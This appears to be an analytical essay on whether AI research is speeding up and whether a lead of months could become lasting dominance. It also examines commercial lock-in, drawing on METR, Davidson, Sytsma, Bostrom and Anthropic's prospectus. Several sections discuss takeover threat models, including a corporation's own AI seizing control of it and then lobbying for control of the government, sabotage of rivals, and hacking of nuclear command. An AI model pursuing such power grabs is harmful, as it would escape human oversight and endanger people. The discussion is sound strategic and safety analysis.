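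The data show that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but they are weak evidence on whether AI caused it. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in the loss mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. A change in how OpenAI measured the loss could also explain some of it. The sevenfold difference also overstates how much faster OpenAI became, because the earlier line was almost flat only because OpenAI was then improving its models mainly through reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect the loss.

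Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI's contribution to grow soon. He reports that when OpenAI upgraded the model it was using on open mathematics problems to one with a loss of about 0.76, the new model began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027", because people have often overlooked simple ideas for years. If he is right, the first company with a good enough model could find many improvements within weeks, while a rival with a slightly worse model might find almost none until its model was good enough too.

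### How well AI does real research tasks

Naam argues that forecasts of runaway progress rely on benchmarks that overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the company. The models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

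A controlled test in July gave a similar impression. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human work, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. With a budget of up to $10,000 per run, Claude Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR checked them.

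Neither result contradicts the doubling at Anthropic. A researcher who hands an AI many 15-minute jobs and checks the answers can work much faster, even if the AI would fail at a week-long project. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as this kind of assistant. The models in the July test are also older than those behind the recent speed-up, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published less.

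Naam's evidence is a stronger objection to the next step, in which AI does whole research projects without people. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete is growing as slowly as Naam finds, full automation could take considerably longer. Until then, human judgement limits both the leader and its followers.

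### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

AI progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three links and examines what METR's findings imply for each.

- From better AI to more research labour. Two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced far more useful labour than Davidson expected, so he now thinks this link is much stronger.
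- From more labour to more research effort overall. Extra labour helps less if researchers must wait for compute to run experiments. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of this worry. It doesn't test the milder version, in which compute becomes the limit only at several times today's pace. Davidson changed his view of this link only slightly.
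- From more research effort to better AI. Some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress simply being easier than before, so he thinks this link is a bit stronger too.

If AI did not cause the speed-up, the explanation must be higher returns to research or faster growth in inputs such as staff. Higher returns would also make the loop stronger once AI provided most of the labour. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

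METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

One possible bottleneck is that some algorithms help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. A company that discovered the method while its training runs were growing might credit the whole fourfold gain to better software, though much of it depended on more compute. Similar gains would stop if compute were fixed.

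Davidson thinks this is a small problem, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their compute doesn't grow much between measurements. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question. If he is wrong, software alone is less likely to produce an explosion, and the companies that can keep enlarging their training runs have a bigger advantage.

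Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, Tech Trenches reports. If a new generation takes four months, the wait keeps Anthropic's best model out of that research for about a tenth of the time. It slows Anthropic by less than that, because researchers can still use the previous model during those two weeks.

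### One company's speed-up or everyone's?

The field has accelerated before without one developer pulling far ahead. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This acceleration was about as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic, but it did not leave OpenAI far ahead because four developers had reasoning models within five and a half months.

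Some of Anthropic's recent speed-up was catching up, as Naam says, and the public ECI scores support him. Anthropic gained 20 points in the 17 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its model of November 2025, or 14 a year. It gained another 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, or 23 a year. The highest score from any developer took ten months to rise by the same 12.5 points, from GPT-5 to Fable 5, or 15 a year. Up to June 2026, Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply, but progress at the frontier of released models had barely sped up.

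A company that is catching up can copy what the leader has already done. By the summer, Anthropic had little left to copy, so its pace since then is better evidence of what AI assistance can do at the frontier. Its unreleased models rose from 175.8 on AECI in August to 186.3 in November, faster than METR's trend. But dprkay suspects that the last unreleased model METR saw belongs to the larger Mythos class, and comparing models of different sizes could make the improvement look faster than it was.

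OpenAI has much the same means of speeding up. It has comparable models, says that AI contributed meaningfully to designing its latest ones, and spends heavily on AI for its researchers. Its pretraining also improved faster in 2026, as Anthropic's did. But no outsider has done an assessment like METR's at OpenAI or Google, so nobody can say whether their pace has doubled too. If AI helps all the leading companies about equally, the number of months between them stays about the same, and the gap in ability grows only in proportion to the pace they share.

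Companies further back are at greater risk of losing ground. They have weaker models to help their researchers, less compute to run them on, and no access to the internal models that Anthropic's staff now use. Their progress could therefore speed up less or later than the leaders'. Even if a developer stayed five months behind, its gap would grow from about 6 points to about 12 if the frontier sped up from 15 points a year to 29, Anthropic's recent rate.

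## Could a lead of months be turned into lasting power?

A lead of months could bring lasting power only if the leader used it faster than rivals and governments could respond. Hacking and persuasion are quick enough, but rivals can often reverse their effects. New weapons and economic growth could bring lasting dominance, but they need factories, energy and testing, which usually take years. A state is therefore better placed than a company to turn a lead in AI into power, and a company whose closest rival is only weeks behind has little time to do it.

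### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence*, has five steps:

1. Once AI reaches roughly human level, it can improve itself until it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. This takeoff takes less time than the lag between the first project and the second.
3. For a while, therefore, only the first project has a superintelligence.
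4. A superintelligence is good enough at strategy, hacking, persuasion and inventing technology to stop every rival from finishing its own.
5. The AI, or whoever controls it, uses this advantage to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

Bostrom treats the second step as an open question. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, he thinks two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time. If it lasts many years, several projects probably would, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible. According to Productivity Readers' summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), a lead of months might be enough.

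People who write about competition between states disagree about the fourth step. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute replies that unless the advantage is immediately decisive, the United States may lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb.

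The bomb is also a counterexample to the fifth step. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its position to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom answers that human leaders hold back because they are unsure of winning, need others to agree, and care about the losses, while a superintelligence might have fewer such restraints.

### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

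Some people expect AI to progress gradually but still think one project could dominate. Kaj Sotala made an early case for this in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). Paul Christiano has described a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

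His first claim is that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expresses this advantage in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. His examples include the wooden fleets of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860.

He then shortens the 30 years in proportion to the pace of progress:

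lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

If progress were 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a developer would need a lead of three years, and at 100 times, about four months. Kokotajlo imagines a leader whose advantage shrinks to six months and compares this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

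He makes two other claims to explain how a project could keep such a lead. Leaks and spying depend on people, so he doesn't expect them to speed up nearly as much as research does. Investors can also support a company for years before it has to sell anything, which lets the company keep its discoveries secret. He accepts that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but argues that far more secrets leak from a whole economy than from one AI project.

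The historical comparison is imperfect because the countries with better ships had already built them, not just designed them. If AI made weapons design 100 times as fast but shipbuilding only twice as fast, the leader would have plans 30 years ahead of its rivals' but a similar navy. A modern army also depends on its suppliers. If the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would have found few places to buy fuel or parts for its aircraft.

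### The correction and the replies

Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that he had also confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the follower is one year behind. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks, and the leader would need to hoard 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

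Whether the leader can hoard that many ideas depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps everything secret, the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in ideas grows. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower gets those too, and the lead in time shrinks a lot. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely as progress is more widely distributed.

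Kokotajlo still thought that a project doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. One commenter on the review thought the correction changed only how long a lead must be to be decisive. Another suggested that leaks and spying might speed up less than technological progress, which would make hoarding easier than in earlier periods. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking lead.

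In a further reply, someone asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo conceded that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". If power does depend on the lead in ideas, a follower could stay two months behind and still become steadily easier to defeat. His correction is therefore a good reason to doubt that leads in time will last, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will become dominant.

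Another commenter thought different projects would become strong at different things. One might have an overwhelming advantage in a single important ability, such as hacking, without being ahead in general. Whether that would be enough to gain lasting power depends on what the ability can be used for.

### From ability to power

A leader could start using an advantage in hacking within days. It could steal a rival's methods or sabotage its training runs, which might turn a lead of weeks into one of months. But defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws, and stolen access ends when the victim notices it. The advantage may also be brief. GLM-5.3, for example, nearly caught up with Claude Mythos within about six months.

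Hacking might do more lasting damage if it disabled a country's nuclear forces. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said they think hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help disrupt a nuclear response. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from missiles aimed using AI, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be vulnerable to hacking. However, an attacker cannot test a first strike, or the malware meant to prepare for one, on the real target, so it can hardly ever be sure that either will work.

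Near-certainty matters because a few surviving warheads can destroy several cities. A strike that is 95% effective against 300 warheads leaves 15. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore regard attempting dominance as an enormous gamble, even for a country with a large lead in AI.

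New weapons would also need factories. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, RAND, 2026) cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A chip plant built four times as fast would still take seven to 20 months. Existing factories could make some weapons sooner, such as small drones, but the leader would still need materials, electricity and field tests. Rivals could also see much of the build-up by satellite.

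A developer could try to gain power through persuasion, which doesn't require factories. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation gaining control of the American government through better lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, perhaps after the corporation's own AI has taken control of the corporation. Winning over a few officials might take weeks, but changing laws or winning elections would usually take months or years, and opponents would also use AI to persuade people. Power won through persuasion can also be lost at the next election unless the winner has gained control of the courts, police or army by then.

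A leader could also try to keep chips from its rivals. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that a leading company could buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for rules that favour it, or attack its rivals' computers. New chip plants take years to build, so a rival couldn't quickly replace the chips it lost.

But buying up new chips works slowly against a rival that already has many. Suppose two companies own the same number, and each year the industry makes as many new chips as the two own combined. If the leader buys every new chip, it has only 1.5 times as many as its rival after three months, and three times as many after a year. Chipmakers also have reason to avoid depending on one customer, and competition authorities could intervene. A government can cut off a foreign rival more easily through export controls, though smuggling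 and rented data centres weaken these controls.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anybody or breaking international rules. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and its growth rate may keep rising. In Davidson's simplest model, growth is proportional to the size of the economy. Here is an example with a leader that starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else grows at 4%:

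| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, but the leader could be far ahead by then.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The White House Council of Economic Advisers has made a similar comparison, suggesting that AI could widen differences in growth between countries as industrialisation did, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies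 are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026).

A country that stopped trading would have to recreate whole industries, including the one that builds chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling at first to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still be on course to win. Such a country could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get better terms.

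Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. A foreign company can take apart a robot and copy it, and American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad. An AI built in the United States might show German workers how to convert their existing factories to make robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. The United States could ban such sales, but at great cost to its own companies. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power, would be most likely to make that effort.

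A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that outgrowing the rest of the world would take less effort than the article suggests. Its reasoning is that if China's economy were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, ideas would still leak to the United States only as fast as humans could spy and copy. This is convincing for secrets that depend on people, but less so for products, which followers may be able to copy faster. MiniMax redirected its collection of Claude's outputs to a new model within 24 hours, and a follower with capable AI could use it to study the leader's machines.

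Even a successful country might lose its advantage once technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson suggests that it could make the advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If each country could claim these resources only in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its share but not increase it.

A company would find all this much harder. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, and estimates that after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a company that owned $1 trillion of it would need about nine years to reach $512 trillion. If it could double its capital every month, it would need nine months. Davidson later added that much more capable AI, after a software intelligence explosion, might shorten the doubling time considerably.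 The company would also need a monopoly on the best AI throughout, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

### The Decisive Economic Advantage model

Sytsma uses simulations to ask when an economic lead would grow instead of fading. His model has a leader and a follower, each a country or bloc of countries, and follows the gaps between them in technology, in use of AI across the economy, and in computing hardware. It measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Leaving out the leader's head start and the limits that hardware can impose, the main relationships are:

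yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

yearly change in hardware gap = m × income gap − e × hardware gap

The follower catches up in technology if *a* is negative, unless something else offsets it. The terms with *d* and *e* represent catching up in the use of AI and in hardware. Three feedback loops can overcome this:

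- In an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive, so better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it.
- In a development flywheel, widespread use of AI produces data that improves the technology, which leads to still wider use. If *a* is negative, this loop wins when b × c is larger than the size of *a* multiplied by *d*.
- In a hardware moat, higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow more use of AI, better technology and still higher income.

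The flywheel can be powerful in theory. In one of Sytsma's examples, *b* and *c* are both 0.9, and the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20% a year if nothing sustained them. The leader pulls away because the product of the reinforcing terms (0.81) is larger than the product of the opposing terms (0.04). In the simulations, however, a shortage of chips usually limits deployment first.

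Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of parameters, drawn evenly from wide ranges, and counted those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years and the gap was still growing. A 100-fold gap in 20 years means that the leader grows about 26% a year faster than the follower. Between about 40% and 60% of runs got there, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded:

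| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Sytsma's own summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach the threshold through an intelligence explosion, though some explosions took only three. The median through accumulation, which covers the other two loops, is 14.5 years.

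In this model, a three-month head start means that the leader gets an extra push in technology, deployment and hardware for three months, which then fades, not that a rival is three months behind. Even the largest push Sytsma allows would put the leader only about 28% ahead in technology after three months, before any feedback. A lead that small can still become a 100-fold gap because the equations are linear. If the gap grows at all, it grows from any starting size, so the model can't show what lag would be too short to matter. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

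The 40–60% figure depends heavily on how often the runs assume an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew *a* from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the threshold, 1,942 had a positive *a*, 80 came from the hardware moat and two from the flywheel. In other words, about 78% of the runs with a positive *a* reached the threshold, compared with about 5% of the others. Changing only the share of runs with a positive *a* to 20% would lower the overall result from 51% to about 20%:

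0.2 × 78% + 0.8 × 5% ≈ 20%

The percentages describe how the model behaves over wide ranges of values, which Sytsma chose because nobody knows the true ones. They are therefore not probabilities that anyone will become dominant. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and never escapes control, and he leaves out alliances, other countries and military power.

In some runs, Sytsma let the follower respond with a strong effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, starting once the leader was five times as rich. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the accumulation cases but only 12% of the intelligence-explosion cases. Starting earlier raised the success rate in the explosion cases to about 25%. If a leader pulled ahead economically without an intelligence explosion, rivals would therefore have years to respond, and often a good chance of success.

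### When the rival is close or the state steps in

If a second developer were only weeks behind, the leader would lose most of the time these arguments assume it has. In Kokotajlo's original calculation, a three-week lead would be worth 30 years only if progress were about 520 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, which is far above Christiano's range. Davidson's company would have to double its physical capital every two and a half days to overtake the rest of the world in three weeks.

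The intelligence-explosion loop would also be weaker. Sytsma calculated the upper limit of *a* by assuming that only the leader has automated AI research. If the follower automates its own research three weeks later, most of that advantage disappears unless progress is so fast that three weeks makes a large difference in ability. Sabotage is the leader's main remaining option because it could begin immediately and lengthen the lead, but the rival would defend itself with an AI almost as recent.

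If both developers are American, the lag between them would matter less in a contest between states than the four to seven months separating the leading American and Chinese companies. The American government could also combine the two developers' chips and methods, which might lengthen the national lead. But while the two compete for foreign customers, they are likely to spread their technology faster than a single company would.

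Christiano's objection to decisive advantage applies mainly to companies. In a remark quoted in Kokotajlo's review, he accepted that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a less direct strategy, in which a coalition of democracies shares the benefits of AI with countries that support it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* equates this with seeking a decisive strategic advantage. That comparison goes too far if members can leave the coalition or restrain its leader, but it is fair if one government controls the AI they all depend on.

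A state can usually take control of an AI company before the company becomes powerful enough to resist. The state can occupy data centres, cut off their electricity and arrest executives, while the company would need years to build comparable physical force. A takeover may be less useful if the researchers refuse to cooperate. The state also needs to know what the company has, and Anthropic had Mythos-class models for one to two months before it announced one.

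State control stops a company from becoming dominant, but it may help whoever controls the state. Davidson worries about a small group that stages a coup and then replaces officials with obedient AI, so that it no longer needs their consent. A rival three weeks behind the leading laboratory would not prevent this if the government had already seized both, or if the army and ministries already relied on the leading laboratory's models and couldn't switch in time.

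## Does the best model lock in customers, revenue and capital?

The best model attracts business customers and investors quickly, but so far it has not stopped rivals from attracting them too. Businesses mostly pay for what they use and can often leave at short notice, and many use several companies' models at once. Anthropic's revenue grew from about a sixth of OpenAI's to roughly the same in a year and a half. Consumers seem to switch less readily, and ChatGPT kept a huge audience while other companies caught up with its models. It is harder to judge whether large businesses that have built their work around one supplier are locked in, because most did so too recently to have had much reason to leave.

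### Why an early lead might last

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery gave three ways in which a company can profit from being first. It can learn or patent things that rivals don't know, buy up scarce assets before rivals need them, or win customers who would then find it hard to leave. They also gave reasons why being second can be better. A follower can copy the pioneer cheaply and wait to see what sells, while the pioneer may be stuck with equipment and habits that suited an earlier technology.

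The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can become permanent if a product gets more valuable as more people adopt it. In his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), two kinds of customer arrive in random order and choose between products A and B. Suppose that the first kind values A at 10 and B at 7, the second kind values A at 7 and B at 10, and every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a product's value. Customers of the second kind will choose A once

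7 + 0.1 × A's adopters > 10 + 0.1 × B's adopters

This happens once A is more than 30 adopters ahead, and everybody chooses A from then on. If the two kinds of customer are equally common, chance alone will eventually put one product that far ahead, after about a thousand adopters on average.

AI customers can choose again every month, and developers release better models several times a year, whereas Arthur's customers choose once, between products whose basic quality never changes. In the example, a new version of B worth 7 more points would win every new customer, even with A 31 adopters ahead. Whether a lead in AI lasts therefore depends on whether an established supplier's advantages outweigh the improvement from one model to the next.

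Two papers from 2024 apply this kind of theory to AI. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition between developers but see pressure towards concentration, because training a model is a large fixed cost that a bigger company can spread over more customers, and because one model can serve many industries. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj emphasise complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to sell an invention, such as computing power and access to customers. They expect the companies that control these assets to dominate the market, and those may not be the companies with the best models.

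### How Anthropic caught up in revenue

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about six times Anthropic's. By mid-2026, press reports put the two about equal. These reports use run rates, which scale up a recent month or so of revenue to a full year.

Firmer figures for Anthropic come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, and from later amendments. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports the annual totals, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* has the results for 2026:

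| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times 2023 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times 2024 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.72 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 145% in three months |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% in three months |

(The first-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters. American rules require an audit of the annual figures but not of the quarterly ones.)

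Run rates can make a fast-growing company look much larger than its accounts do. Press reports put Anthropic's run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, but its revenue for all of 2024 was $386 million. Both figures can be right, because most of the growth came late in the year.

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI still relies on press figures, and the two companies may count sales differently. IT之家 reports that when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic signs the contract itself and pays the cloud company a fee. Anthropic can therefore probably count the full price as revenue. A developer that let the cloud company sign the contract would usually count only its own share.

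OpenAI's early lead did not keep Anthropic out of the market, but Anthropic's growth doesn't show that OpenAI's customers left. OpenAI earned most of its early revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, whereas Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, and both companies grew quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in December 2025, when Anthropic was still well behind, that the most likely outcome might be for Anthropic's revenue to pass OpenAI's within a year.

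Anthropic's weaker summer in 2026 is a better test of customer loyalty. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the third-quarter slowdown partly to the quality of its models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to recover after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. The company's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*.

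A 14% rise in the month after a strong release fits Mowshowitz's explanation, but one month is little evidence, and seasonal demand may also have contributed. Revenue still rose by 47% during the summer, when customers with no attachment to Anthropic might have cut their spending. But if customers had been completely locked in, they would have cared less about how Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's.

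### What it costs a business to switch

A business that switches to another developer's model has to retest its software, rewrite some of its prompts and retrain its staff. Switching can be a small job for a program that only sends text to a model and receives a reply, because many developers accept requests in the same format.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many developers' models through one connection. New models gained users rapidly, and their use levelled off within weeks. Some new models mainly took demand from competing models, while others mainly brought in new users. Apps commonly used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing.

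Fradkin thinks the findings, including multi-homing, point to real differences between models, which could let developers keep customers and charge more. An app might use two models because it sends hard programming problems to an expensive one and routine summaries to a cheap one. OpenRouter's customers are also more likely than most to switch models, because they chose a service that makes switching easy.

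Anthropic's larger customers have much of the same freedom. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and much of its revenue is under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter alone. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

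Customers move quickly from one model to another. *Anthropic's S-1*, by OnlyCFO, reports that over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months. A traditional software company can sell a product for years after developing it, but Anthropic has to keep paying for research just to maintain its revenue.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and that the differences between advanced models may narrow, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the 80% figure.

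Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, after allowing for those who left or spent less. The figure mostly measures growth rather than loyalty. It would be the same if customers responsible for half the original spending had left and the rest had increased theirs 18-fold.

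Most of the large customers are also new. More than 11,900 businesses each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, so nearly nine in ten reached that level within nine months. That is too recent to show whether they would stay with Anthropic if it were behind for a year.

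Some businesses already depend heavily on their AI supplier. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra says in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams with a backup plan barely noticed, while everyone else scrambled. In a Zapier poll of 500 American executives, 47% said their company would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. Zapier benefits from this worry because it sells software that connects businesses to many AI services. Both examples also involve losing a supplier suddenly, which is much harder than moving to another over several months.

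These costs may be growing as businesses adopt more of Anthropic's products, because a tool that thousands of employees use every day is harder to replace than the model behind a program. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's $100,000 customers used both its platform for building software and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025.

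### Learning, networks and distribution

A developer with many users sees more of what people want and where its model fails, which could help it train a better one. This advantage was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead, even though ChatGPT gave it by far the largest audience. Anthropic, with far fewer consumers, took the ECI record in June 2026. Developers also generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default, which limits what they can learn from the professional work that brings in much of their revenue.

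Anthropic may learn more from its own use of Claude, which wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves its successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. A strong model would give Anthropic this advantage whether or not its customers were loyal.

Network effects look weak so far. A telephone becomes more useful when more people own one, but one company's use of Claude does little to make it more useful to another. A popular model can still attract people who build add-ons for it, which makes it more useful to all its users. But many of these add-ons can often work with other companies' models too, because developers have adopted a shared standard for connecting models to other software. Anthropic published this standard, the Model Context Protocol,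 in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025.

Distribution matters more, but other companies control much of it. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, and cloud companies accounted for 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Google also sells its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft offer models from several developers. According to IT之家, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies may put their own needs, or competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic when they allocate computing power.

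This fits the prediction of Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, though Anthropic has kept control of its prices and customer contracts. A cloud company that sells several models benefits no matter which one is best, so it has less reason than the leading developer to keep customers on one model.

### The falling price of yesterday's best model

A lead is worth less commercially if rivals can soon offer the same ability much more cheaply. According to figures from the investment research company Morningstar, reported by TechCentral.ie, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. The price therefore halved roughly every four months over about 22 months. Customers will pay a lot for a new ability, but only for a short time.

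Prices have fallen as more companies have entered the market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. A statistical test placed a break in the trend in May 2024, when Du thinks competition replaced technology as the main cause of the decline. A test of timing can't establish the cause, but Du also found that the market had become less concentrated, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. This index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so dividing 10,000 by it gives the equivalent number of equal-sized companies:

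10,000 ÷ 4,558 = 2.2 companies

10,000 ÷ 2,086 = 4.8 companies

The market went from the first level to the second in three years. Du also estimates how prices rise with training costs. On that estimate, a model that costs ten times as much to train sells for only about 2.7 times as much per token. An expensive model would therefore have to be used much more, or cost much less to run, to recover its training cost.

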